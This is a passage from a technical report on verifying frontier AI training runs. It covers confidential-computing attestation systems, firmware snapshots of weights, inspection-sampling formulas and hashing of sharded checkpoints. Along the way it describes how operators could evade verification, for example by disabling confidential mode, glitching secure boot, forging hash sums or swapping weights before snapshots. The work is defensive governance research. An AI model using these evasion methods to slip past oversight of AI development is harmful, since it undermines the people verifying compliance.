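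Neither list includes the optimizer state, but the approved software could easily hash it too, and matching weights are enough for a link without it. The lists also lack a sequence number. A VM that the operator can restart at will has no obvious place to store a counter, so an outside log would probably have to keep the count.

Metered compute is harder to add. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that Nvidia's tools for tracing GPU operations switch off in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. Nvidia also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers. Software in the VM can still measure elapsed time, which gives chip-seconds, and estimate FLOP from model size and the amount of data. But it can't use the ordinary profiling tools to check that estimate against what the chip did.

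### What the hashing costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each job with and without their measurements. They trained GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. They also fine-tuned models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights using LoRA, a method that trains only a small adapter.

| Job | Training data | Without measurements | With measurements | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
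| Train GPT-2 | in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| Train GPT-2 | on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B | in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B | on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| Quantize Llama-3.1-8B | none | 12.90 min | 13.55 min | 4.81% |

Each percentage is the extra time as a share of the longer run, so GPT-2's extra 24 minutes are reported as 5.61% although they lengthened the job by 5.9%. The highest percentage reported for fine-tuning is 2.27%, for Phi-4-Mini with its data on disk, but the times reported for that model give about 1.4%.

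The multiset hash accounts for most of the overhead in the disk cases, at about 2.4 milliseconds per record. That is about 6% of the 43 milliseconds of computation per record for GPT-2, but less than 1% of the 311 milliseconds for Llama. The share would presumably be even smaller for a frontier model.

Hashing the model takes the same time however long the job runs. The 15-gigabyte Llama model took about 15 seconds to answer a single prompt without measurements and 43 seconds with them, because the VM had to hash the whole model first. That delay is negligible over a four-hour job. But the prototype hashes only about half a gigabyte per second, so a terabyte checkpoint would take around half an hour unless many processors shared the work.

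The comparison runs were already using confidential computing, so these figures show only what the records add.

### What the protocol proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also tested their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible sequences of messages for an attack. In their model, the attacker controls the host, the network and the disk but cannot break hashes or signatures. They tried four versions, with data in memory or on disk and output public or private. In each, Tamarin confirmed that the verifier accepts a quote only if the host had installed the named image, the inputs had entered protected memory and the quoting enclave had signed the report after verifying its checksum. The slowest version took about 90 seconds to check.

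This proof is good evidence that an operator can't forge or swap messages to get a false quote accepted. It doesn't show that the training software is correct, because its model represents a whole training run as a function that always returns the correct output. A script that failed to hash half the weights could satisfy the same proof. The model also treats the GPU and VM as a single unit, which assumes the key exchange has already worked, and it excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

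### Earlier systems: Laminator, Atlas and AICert

PAL\*M extends *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by several of the same researchers. Laminator trains models on the CPU alone, inside an Intel SGX enclave, which protects one program's memory rather than a whole virtual machine. The enclave signs a statement that a model came from a particular dataset, architecture and set of training settings. The researchers wanted to make model cards, the short documents that describe a model, harder to falsify. Laminator works for classifiers, but Chantasantitam and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models, because they need GPUs and their datasets are too big for the enclave.

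*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) comes closest to the hash chain that checkpoint linking needs. Its software hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage of the model's development and signs the results with a key generated in a TDX environment. Each new record contains the hash of the earlier record for every input that passed verification.

PAL\*M's quotes link two jobs only when their model hashes match. An Atlas record points to a particular earlier record, which would show which job came first if two jobs had produced identical checkpoints. If a checkpoint had no earlier record, the new record would still include its hash, so the checkpoint would be visible as unlinked. A trusted party keeps the records in an append-only log, where later changes are detectable.

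Atlas doesn't attest to the GPU, however. It protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but the verifier has no signed evidence of what the GPU did with it. Chantasantitam and colleagues also criticise Atlas for hashing whole files, because the operator could change a dataset between the hash and a later read. Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small language models and report an overhead below 8%, a result they call preliminary. Like PAL\*M, Atlas leaves distributed training to future work.

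AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, uses an older and simpler technology, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component that records hashes of a computer's software as it starts. It stores them in registers that software can add to but can't set freely, because each new value is a hash of the old value and the new entry. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that AICert adds the base model and other inputs to register 14 before training, and the resulting files to register 8 afterwards. The TPM then signs all the registers together, so this record contains a parent link too.

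AICert also reports the compute used, which it takes from the training software. Mithril Security argues that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time. This is probably true for an honest operator, since few jobs run near peak speed. But the figure is only as reliable as the software that calculates it, so a verifier would also want the peak-speed calculation as an upper limit.

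More seriously, a TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's memory, so an operator that controls the host could let the approved software start, wait for the TPM to record it, and then alter the program while it runs. AICert also relies on the cloud provider to confirm that the signing key is genuine, which is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider but much less so when the provider is the party under inspection. The documentation also mentions SHA-1 hashes for some inputs. Researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017, so a lineage record should use SHA-256 or something stronger.

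### Keeping the model in the CPU beside an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, including Nvidia's V100, A100 and RTX 4090. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such chips without trusting them. It was designed to prove that a company had trained a model with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no one person's data affects the result much. The same architecture could support lineage records.

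A confidential VM on an AMD processor holds the official copy of the model and optimizer state. For each training step:

1. The VM tells the GPU which batch of data to use.
2. The GPU calculates the gradient, limits the influence of each example, and sends the VM the average.
3. The VM makes a secret random choice, with a 10% chance of recalculating the gradient itself and comparing the two results.
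4. The VM adds the privacy noise and updates the official model and optimizer state.
5. The VM sends the GPU a short random seed, from which the GPU recreates the noise and makes the same update to its own copy.

The random checks are needed because the GPU could return false gradients that pull the official model towards one trained elsewhere. If the GPU cheats in M steps and the VM checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one false step is

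1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 10%, the VM has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps, but only a 41% chance of catching at least one of five. The VM can't require identical results, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently. It accepts small differences but keeps a running total of those it finds, so that an operator can't hide a large change in many small ones.

This arrangement is attractive for checkpoint linking because the weights and optimizer state are already in protected memory. The VM could hash both at every load and save, regardless of what the GPU did. It could also count the training steps and calculate the model FLOP itself, but these totals would not include any other work the GPU did.

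Ge and colleagues measured overheads of 4.4% to 14.9% on small language models with one GPU. Running everything inside the confidential VM took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as using the GPU alone. Their baseline was training with differential privacy, which is slower than ordinary training, so the percentage could be higher for other jobs. They also used LoRA, so the GPU sent back gradients only for a small adapter. If all the weights of a billion-weight model were trained, the GPU would send back about 4 gigabytes of gradients at each step, and the CPU would have to update every weight. The checks would also be slower, because the CPU has to repeat the GPU's work. The design seems better suited to fine-tuning on older hardware than to large pre-training runs.

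The five systems differ mainly in how they treat the GPU:

| System | Protection for the software | Treatment of the GPU | What the signed evidence connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX enclave | No GPU | Data and settings to the trained model |
| Atlas | Intel TDX VM | Not attested | Input files and their earlier records to the output |
| AICert | TPM records the software but doesn't protect memory | Not attested | Base model and data to the trained model |
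| PAL\*M | Intel TDX VM | Attested H100 | Starting model and data to the fine-tuned model |
| Ge and colleagues | AMD confidential VM | Untrusted, with random checks | Declared training method to the final model |

### From one GPU to a cluster

GPUs training a model together constantly exchange gradients and other intermediate results. Protecting only the connection between each GPU and the VM would leave that traffic exposed. In confidential mode, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

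Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared training runs with confidential protection on and off on a single host with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Protection slowed training by about 10% to 13%. They used two of their own models, each with a little over 40 billion weights, so this is a much more realistic test than GPT-2 on one chip. If the same slowdown applied to the 87-day job described earlier, it would add about ten days.

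Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted communication between the GPUs. The calculations run at almost full speed. Well-configured systems that only answer users' prompts lose 1% to 3% of their speed, because they spend a smaller share of their time exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the environment was secure. They did not include the time needed for attestation and starting the VM.

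Moving a checkpoint into the VM for hashing shouldn't be a serious obstacle on such a host. Encrypted copies between the VM and one GPU run at about 10 gigabytes per second. Each GPU's encrypted session uses only one CPU core, so adding threads doesn't help, but several GPUs can copy at once. A checkpoint for a model with 41 billion weights takes 492 gigabytes if it stores the weights and Adam's two averages at four bytes per number. Eight GPUs could copy that in about 6 seconds if they all ran at full rate. PAL\*M's prototype would then take about 15 minutes to hash it, so the hashing needs more improvement than the encrypted link.

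There is much less evidence about training across several hosts. Asad and Grunseid describe it as structurally harder in confidential mode and didn't measure it. They also didn't test rack-scale systems, in which NVLink joins GPUs in different hosts. Nvidia's hardware may support larger protected groups than the eight GPUs they used, but an operator can't use their 10% to 13% figure to estimate the overhead of a larger group.

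The network is one difficulty because GPUs in a large cluster often pass data directly to network cards, and ordinary network cards are outside the trusted boundary. Sending the data through the VM would protect it, but the encrypted copies run at only a fifth of the 50 gigabytes per second that a common 400-gigabit network card can carry. Training across hosts could therefore slow down considerably unless the GPUs or network cards did the encryption themselves.

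The records would have to cover the whole cluster too. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could produce a quote for its own part of the dataset, and that multiplying the multiset hashes could then give one hash for the whole dataset. They leave open how a verifier should handle so many quotes, or a machine that misbehaves. For the model, one VM could sign the combined record described earlier on behalf of the others. This looks feasible with existing attestation, but somebody would have to write and examine the new software.

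Confidential mode is also optional. An operator who wants to hide a job can switch it off from the host, and the same eight GPUs will then train faster and produce no quotes. A verifier relying on today's confidential GPUs would need either compute accounting to find the missing chip time, or both an agreement that the data centre's GPUs must stay in confidential mode and a way to check that they do.

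## Could firmware or an added processor record the weights instead?

Whatever training software the operator chooses, a chip needs firmware to run. Firmware is the low-level code that controls the hardware. Shavit therefore proposed having the firmware record the weights, so that an operator couldn't avoid the record by switching off confidential mode or using a training script that skips the approved save function.

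### Snapshots at random moments

In Shavit's design, the firmware on each chip takes snapshots at random moments, on average once every ten days per chip in his example. Each snapshot copies the chip's shard of the weights to the operator's storage. The firmware briefly stops the chip and hashes the shard in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that holds a model during training. The hash either stays on the chip or goes to a trusted server, in which case the chip resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.

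The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Shavit also considers having a trusted server request the snapshots, which would allow fewer snapshots, but the operator could delay the request while swapping the weights.

At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a job on 10,000 chips would produce 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every 86 seconds. Chips that train a model together work in step, so one frozen chip can hold up all the others. If each snapshot froze its chip for a second, the job would lose about 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips it would lose almost 12%, so a very large cluster would need shorter freezes or fewer snapshots.

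### Snapshots compared with hashing at load and save

Suppose job A has a lineage record, and the operator then trains A's checkpoint further with software that never creates a lineage record. Hashing at load and save would miss the second job. With random snapshots, the second job would leave about 1,000 hashes a day, and the operator would have to explain any that the verifier found.

Each hash reveals little by itself, though, because it covers one shard at one moment and doesn't identify a parent checkpoint. It will also rarely match the hash of a saved checkpoint, because training changes the weights at every step and most snapshots fall between saves. To explain a snapshot, the operator has to supply a "training transcript" with the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. The verifier then re-runs part of the training to see whether it produces roughly the same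 shard. With a lineage record, finding the parent takes one table lookup.

In a split run, a snapshot from job B would fit a transcript that openly starts from A's checkpoint, and that transcript would show the verifier the link. If the operator claimed that B started from random weights, a snapshot from B's first few hours would be hard to explain, because the weights would already reflect all of A's training. The operator would need a false transcript that got from random weights to those weights in a few hours.

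Shavit also suggests that the firmware log a hash of the settings and training data at the start of a job, so that the operator can't invent them later to fit the snapshots. Including the parent checkpoint's hash in this commitment would add the missing link between jobs. The link would still be only the operator's claim, but later snapshots could contradict it. Shavit doesn't see an obvious way to commit to data that a model generates during training, as in some reinforcement learning. The parent's hash would still be available at the start of such a job.

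### How many chips the verifier has to inspect

An operator with physical access to a chip might disable the logging, so Shavit doesn't rely on remote reports alone. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them at the data centre or a neutral site. An inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The verifier needs to find only one chip with evidence of the run, and the number of inspections this takes is

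s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

where:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the operator owns
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
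- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days

The run needs H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). A chip that took part has at least one snapshot from a monitoring period with probability 1 − e^(−f × T_m). Multiplying these probabilities gives q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. Over the whole run the verifier makes sT/T_m inspections, which all miss with probability (1 − q)^(sT/T_m). The formula keeps this probability at most 1 − p.

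One row of Shavit's table lists a training run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP, an operator with 100,000 chips, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day and a 90% chance of detection. He assumes each chip is an Nvidia H100 performing 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

1. Each chip does 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP per day.
2. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year.
3. A randomly chosen chip took part with probability 314/100,000, or 0.314%.
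4. Over 30 days, a chip that took part has at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
5. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.298%.
6. log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 every 30 days.

The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but the figure of 771 requires a 365-day run and a 30-day monitoring period. The discrepancy makes little difference, because a 30-day run on 3,820 chips would need 758 inspections a year.

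The operator gains little by changing how many chips it uses and how long the run lasts. If it uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but the verifier makes ten times as many inspections before the run ends. Shavit calculates that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

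When H is also the legal limit, a snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The formula therefore applies to the next H FLOP, and the 771 inspections give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP under a limit of 10^25. In the earlier example of a 1.2×10^26 FLOP run under a limit of 10^26, only snapshots from the last 2×10^25 FLOP would count as evidence, and catching one would take roughly 380 inspections a year under the same assumptions.

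Smaller runs take many more inspections to find. With 100,000 chips, finding a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14×10^23 FLOP) would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while finding one of 1.27×10^26 FLOP would take only 60. The assumption that chips always run at full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the operator would need 2.5 times as many chips and the 771 inspections would fall to about 308. Faster chips would raise the number of inspections, because fewer of them can do the same work.

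Several operators could also each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

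### Keeping the right firmware on the chip

The snapshots depend on the chip running the firmware that takes them. With secure boot, a chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer could decline to sign any new version that lacks logging. Older versions that lack it would still have valid signatures, but rollback protection blocks them by keeping a version number in secure memory and rejecting anything older. The operator might also postpone the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit would have chips attest at an earlier date that they had installed it.

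The H100 appears to have rollback protection already, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that it probably isn't secure enough to withstand a state. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, unsigned firmware can pass the check.

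A treaty also raises the problem of who signs the firmware. A chipmaker could collude with an operator, or with its own government, and sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would accept an update only if a set number of parties had signed it, such as four out of five. To stop operators from ignoring updates, the hardware could require a licence that expires and specifies the oldest permitted firmware version. With a three-month licence, an operator could delay an update for at most three months.

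### Finding the weights, the training jobs and the exempt chips

Firmware has no built-in way to identify which part of the memory holds the weights, because different training programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the operator says contain weights, together with the compiled code running on the chip. An inspector could later match this code to the operator's source code and work out where the weights were. Changes to standard tools such as PyTorch might make this easier. A stricter alternative is for a trusted server to check and sign every program before the chip will run it, much as Apple does for iPhone apps. Both approaches could expose code that the operator wants to keep secret. The approved software in a confidential VM can already locate the weights, because it loads them itself.

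Telling training from other work is harder. Data centres also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to recognise a training job. (Answering users' prompts is easier to handle, because the model's weights are in memory and the firmware can record them as usual.) Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative settings, and he notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators trying to fool them.

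Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a test of this kind. He recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current a GPU drew while idle, training a model or answering prompts. He fitted a statistical model to only the idle and prompt-answering periods, so that it would flag anything unlike them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways.

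This is encouraging for a data centre that claims to do no training. But if the operator secretly trains during the original recording, the method can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested addressing this weakness by giving an inspector temporary access to the code while somebody records the reference measurements. Kimpson's recordings also didn't include scientific computing, so Shavit's climate example remains unresolved. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to estimate GPU activity without trusted hardware, using measurements such as GPU memory use. Methods like these might show where to look for missing snapshots, but they can't connect one checkpoint to another.

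Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt from logging until there is a reliable way to recognise training. He would also like to exempt chips used for teaching and small experiments, where compliance would be too burdensome. The guarantee then covers only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor, and the verifier has to press for access to more over time. Even a small exemption leaves room for a lot of unmonitored training. If 1% of 100,000 H100s were exempt, those 1,000 chips could do about 1.3×10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, which is more than the EU threshold.

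### Where a guarantee processor could sit

A separate processor could do the recording instead of the GPU's own firmware. This is the guarantee processor in FlexHEG, the system whose receipts follow data from chip to chip. It could be small and simple enough for its makers to publish the design, so a verifier could examine it without access to the chipmaker's trade secrets. What it can read depends on its position. Petrie and Aarne consider these options, among others:

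| Position | What the processor could read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | The chip's state, including its memory | Needs the chipmaker's help |
| Inside the HBM | Weights and gradients directly | Current HBM has little or no programmable computing power |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and GPU memory through direct memory access | Doesn't carry traffic that stays inside the server |
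| PCIe slot (a standard expansion slot) | GPU memory through direct memory access | Off the main data path, so its readings are easier to falsify |
| Server management module | Power use, and possibly GPU memory | Also off the main data path |

Direct memory access lets one device read another's memory without going through the main processor. The card in the PCIe slot relies on it entirely, and the data may pass through several components on the way. An operator who controlled one of those components could send the card false memory contents.

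The chip itself is the hardest place to tamper with. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which have access to the entire GPU, so a firmware update might be enough to make them record the weights. But outsiders can't easily check what firmware on a proprietary chip does. A new, dedicated block on the chip could have a public design, but it would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

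Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for an outside group to modify. Data centres can already replace it with another manufacturer's card, and it carries the traffic between servers. For checkpoint linking, it could hash a checkpoint arriving from networked storage and hash the new one as it leaves. A checkpoint loaded from a disk inside the server might not pass through the card, so the card would also need to read the GPU's memory.

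Confidential mode makes that difficult, because the GPU treats a guarantee processor in a PCIe slot as an outside device. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's current version blocks direct memory access by other companies' devices, so an operator can't simply add such a card to the confidential GPUs described earlier and have both kinds of record. The GPU would first need a way to check the processor's attestation and admit the processor to the trusted boundary. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may have to relax the restriction anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

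### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a FlexHEG system could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, through either a firmware update or added parts. Building it into new chips would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in late 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would then take four more years to spread widely enough.

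Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and implement. They give FlexHEG the same rating and estimate two to five years. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. These estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They think logging would probably be useful even on existing chips, which are less secure.

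The prototypes are further behind than these timetables might suggest. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power use and doesn't read weights. A year later, Ansari gave on-chip metering and guarantee processors a low readiness rating because they lacked working prototypes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that hashes the network traffic of an AI cluster, so the two sides wouldn't have to agree on a processor they both trust. A device on the network cables doesn't need permission to read a GPU's memory. But it would need unencrypted traffic or the encryption keys to link checkpoints, because the same checkpoint encrypted with two different keys gives two unrelated hashes.

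## How is a checkpoint hashed when it is split across thousands of chips?

Two copies of the same checkpoint can have unrelated hashes, even without encryption, because the operator changed the number of chips. For checkpoint linking, the hash should depend on the model's numbers and their positions in the model, regardless of which chip holds them.

### How training divides a model

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers divide it in several ways at once. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a checkpointing system that ByteDance used to train a model with 405 billion weights on 8,960 GPUs. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's layers into 16 groups. Tensor parallelism split the large matrices in each group across 8 chips. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix.) One copy of the model occupied 16 × 8 = 128 chips. Data parallelism ran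 70 of these copies side by side, each on different training data, for a total of 8,960 chips.

Every copy of the model holds the same weights, but a sharded optimizer saves memory by storing a different part of the optimizer state with each copy.

Distributed checkpoint formats mostly follow this division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that with PyTorch's standard tool, the chips' processes write their own shards in parallel. *DataStates-LLM* (2024) notes that DeepSpeed, another common training library, also puts shards in separate files by default, leaving developers many files to manage. ByteCheckpoint builds on PyTorch's format. Each process writes one file for the model, one for the optimizer and one for extras such as the state of the random number generator, so 8,192 chips produce more than 24,000 files. A single metadata file records each piece's tensor name,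 its position in the full tensor, and its location in the files.

### Why hashing the files fails

Suppose job A trains a model on 4,096 chips and saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint, about 3.4 GB per chip. Job B loads it on 8,192 chips and saves it again without training. The model is identical, but each chip now writes about 1.7 GB, so none of the new files' hashes match the old ones. A Merkle root over the file hashes would also be different.

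Job B could instead hash A's files as it reads them. This works if B reads every file in full and nobody has rewritten them. But when ByteCheckpoint loads a model into a new arrangement (called resharding), each chip reads only the pieces it needs, so possibly no chip reads a whole file. Rewriting is also common. Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance's engineers ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded new files. An operator could do the same to hide the link to A, and the new files would look like a checkpoint with no known origin.

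Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases of resharding when pre-training resumed, 13,080 between stages of training, and 19,844 for evaluations. In one test, a model with 70 billion weights moved from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800 and back, and loading it took about a minute each way. A verifier that relied on file hashes would fail to confirm thousands of honest links and couldn't tell them from dishonest ones.

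### A fixed grid over the whole tensor

The remedy is to define the blocks before anyone decides how many chips to use.

1. The approved software lists the model's tensors in a standard order, with each one's full shape and number format.
2. It divides each full tensor into blocks of a standard size. The boundaries depend on positions in the full tensor, not in a chip's shard.
3. Each chip hashes the blocks it holds, wherever they are in its memory. Each hash includes the tensor's name and the block's position.
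4. The software combines the block hashes in the standard order into one Merkle root.

Take a 4×4 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 16, divided into four 2×2 blocks:

| | Columns 1–2 | Columns 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–2 | Block A: 1, 2, 5, 6 | Block B: 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Rows 3–4 | Block C: 9, 10, 13, 14 | Block D: 11, 12, 15, 16 |

Two chips can share this matrix by rows or by columns:

| Split | Chip 1's file | Chip 2's file | Chip 1's blocks | Chip 2's blocks |
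|---|---|---|---|---|
| By rows | 1 to 8 | 9 to 16 | A and B | C and D |
| By columns | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15, 16 | A and C | B and D |

The files are different, but the four blocks are the same, so their hashes are the same. In both cases the root is

root = H(H(h_A, h_B), H(h_C, h_D))

where H is the hash function and h_A is the hash of block A. With the row split, chip 1 can combine h_A and h_B itself and send a single hash. With the column split, it holds A and C, which aren't neighbours in the tree, so it sends both hashes and another device combines them with chip 2's. The weights stay where they are.

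A split can also cut through a block. If chip 1 had the first three rows and chip 2 had only the last, each would hold half of C and half of D. One chip would have to send its halves to the other before those blocks could be hashed. Sharded optimizers often produce awkward cuts, because some of them lay the numbers out in one long line and cut it into equal lengths. Wan and colleagues give the example of a 3×2 tensor cut mid-row into two pieces of three numbers each. ByteCheckpoint describes each piece as two smaller rectangles, so it doesn't have to reassemble the tensor. For a model with 30 billion weights on 64 GPUs, this reduced the processing time from 5.84 seconds to 0.19. Hashing software could use the rectangles' coordinates to work out which numbers a chip is missing.

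Small blocks reduce the data that chips must exchange at these cuts, but they produce more hashes. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 14-terabyte checkpoint has 1.7 billion blocks, and their 32-byte hashes add up to 55 GB. Each chip should instead combine its hashes in standard groups of 128 and send one hash per group, which would reduce the total to about 0.43 GB. It would send individual hashes only where a cut divides a group.

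*TAO* (2025), a system for checking the results of neural networks, already standardises part of the hashing process. It sorts the tensors by name and hashes each one's bytes together with its number format, shape and stride. The stride describes how the numbers are arranged in memory, so storing the same matrix column by column could change the hash. TAO also computes one hash per tensor, and a chip that holds only part of a tensor can't do this alone. For lineage records, the software should leave out the stride and hash each tensor in smaller blocks.

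Tensor names are harder to standardise. Developers on ByteDance's platform mainly use three training frameworks, each with its own file format. Two frameworks may use different names for the same tensor, or one may store a single matrix where the other stores three. The approved software therefore needs a translation table for each framework it supports. Without one, an honest developer who switched frameworks would appear to have loaded a checkpoint of unknown origin.

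### Merkle trees compared with sums

A Merkle tree needs the block hashes in the right order, but some other hashes can be combined in any order, which is convenient when thousands of chips finish at different times. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes LtHash, a lattice hash that Facebook used to check copies of a database. LtHash turns each piece of data into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 65,535, which take up 2 KB. To combine two hashes, it adds the matching numbers and subtracts 65,536 from any sum that reaches 65,536 or more. If hashes had only two numbers, (60,000, 10) and (10,000, 20) would combine to (4,464, 30).

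For a model with blocks b_1, b_2 and so on, the formula is

LtHash = Σ h(i, b_i) mod 2^16

The position i is needed because swapping two blocks would otherwise leave the sum unchanged. In the 4×4 example, one chip adds the hashes of A and C, the other adds those of B and D, and the total is the same as with the row split. Each chip sends 2 KB however many blocks it holds, so 8,192 chips send 17 MB in all. The chips still have to agree on how the checkpoint is divided into blocks, because a different division would give a different sum.

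LtHash is also easy to update. When one block changes, the software subtracts the old block's hash and adds the new one's. This would help with fine-tuning that leaves most layers unchanged, and with incremental checkpoints, which save only the weights that changed. It wouldn't help much in pre-training, where nearly every weight changes at every step. A Merkle tree can also be updated without rehashing everything, but Facebook points out that this requires keeping the whole tree in memory.

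The main disadvantage of a sum is that it can't prove anything about a single block. An operator could show an auditor a false block, subtract its hash from the total, and claim that the remainder came from the rest of the model. The auditor would need the whole model to check that claim. With a Merkle tree, an auditor can check one of 1.7 billion blocks against the root using 31 other hashes.

PAL\*M's multiset hash for datasets can also process records in any order, but its prototype takes 2.4 milliseconds per record. At that rate, a chip with 209,000 blocks of 8,192 bytes would need over eight minutes to hash them all.

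| Method | Size of result | Combined in any order? | Can prove one block? | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with SHA-256 | 32 bytes | No | Yes | Nobody being able to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash |
| LtHash | 2 KB | Yes | No | The difficulty of a lattice problem: finding small whole-number multiples of given lists of numbers that add up to zero |
| Multiset hash, as in PAL\*M | 256 bytes | Yes | No | The difficulty of computing discrete logarithms (finding an unknown exponent) modulo a large prime |

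The sum must be long enough to resist forgery. An operator can change the last digit of a few weights in a block without noticeably affecting the model. It can prepare millions of versions of millions of blocks, then search for a combination with the sum it wants. The generalized birthday attack, a well-known shortcut for this search, takes roughly 2^(2√n) steps for an n-bit sum. LtHash's sum is 2 KB, or 16,384 bits, so the attack would take about 2^256 steps, which is infeasible. But *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a tool for hashing models on GPUs, uses a version with only 64 bytes, or 512 bits. The attack would then take roughly 2^45 steps, which a data centre could manage.

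A Merkle tree seems the better choice for lineage records because it relies on the most familiar assumption, and 0.43 GB of hashes is not a serious burden for a cluster that has just saved 14 terabytes.

### Missing shards, mixed steps and duplicate copies

A root can be valid even if it covers only part of the model. If chip 2 fails in the row split, for example, H(h_A, h_B) is still a correct root for the first two rows. The software must therefore check that every position in every tensor appears exactly once, and include the list of tensors and their shapes in the hash. It should take that list from the model in protected memory. If it used the metadata file on the operator's disk, the operator could delete a tensor from the list and then change that tensor without affecting the root.

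The pieces must also come from the same training step. If half the chips hash their weights after step 5,000 and the rest after step 5,001, the root corresponds to a model that never existed. This could happen by accident if a machine is slow or crashes during a save. Each chip can attach the step number and a random identifier for that save to its hashes, and the device combining them can reject any that don't match.

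Data parallelism puts copies of the same weights on many chips, so the device combining the hashes must count each block only once. Otherwise, the sum in a lattice hash would depend on the number of copies. Checkpointing systems usually save only one copy, and ByteCheckpoint divides that work among the chips holding the copies so that no group of chips delays the others. But if the chips also hash only one copy, the other copies could differ without anyone noticing, for example because of a hardware fault. It would be safer for every chip to hash everything it holds and for the software to compare the copies.

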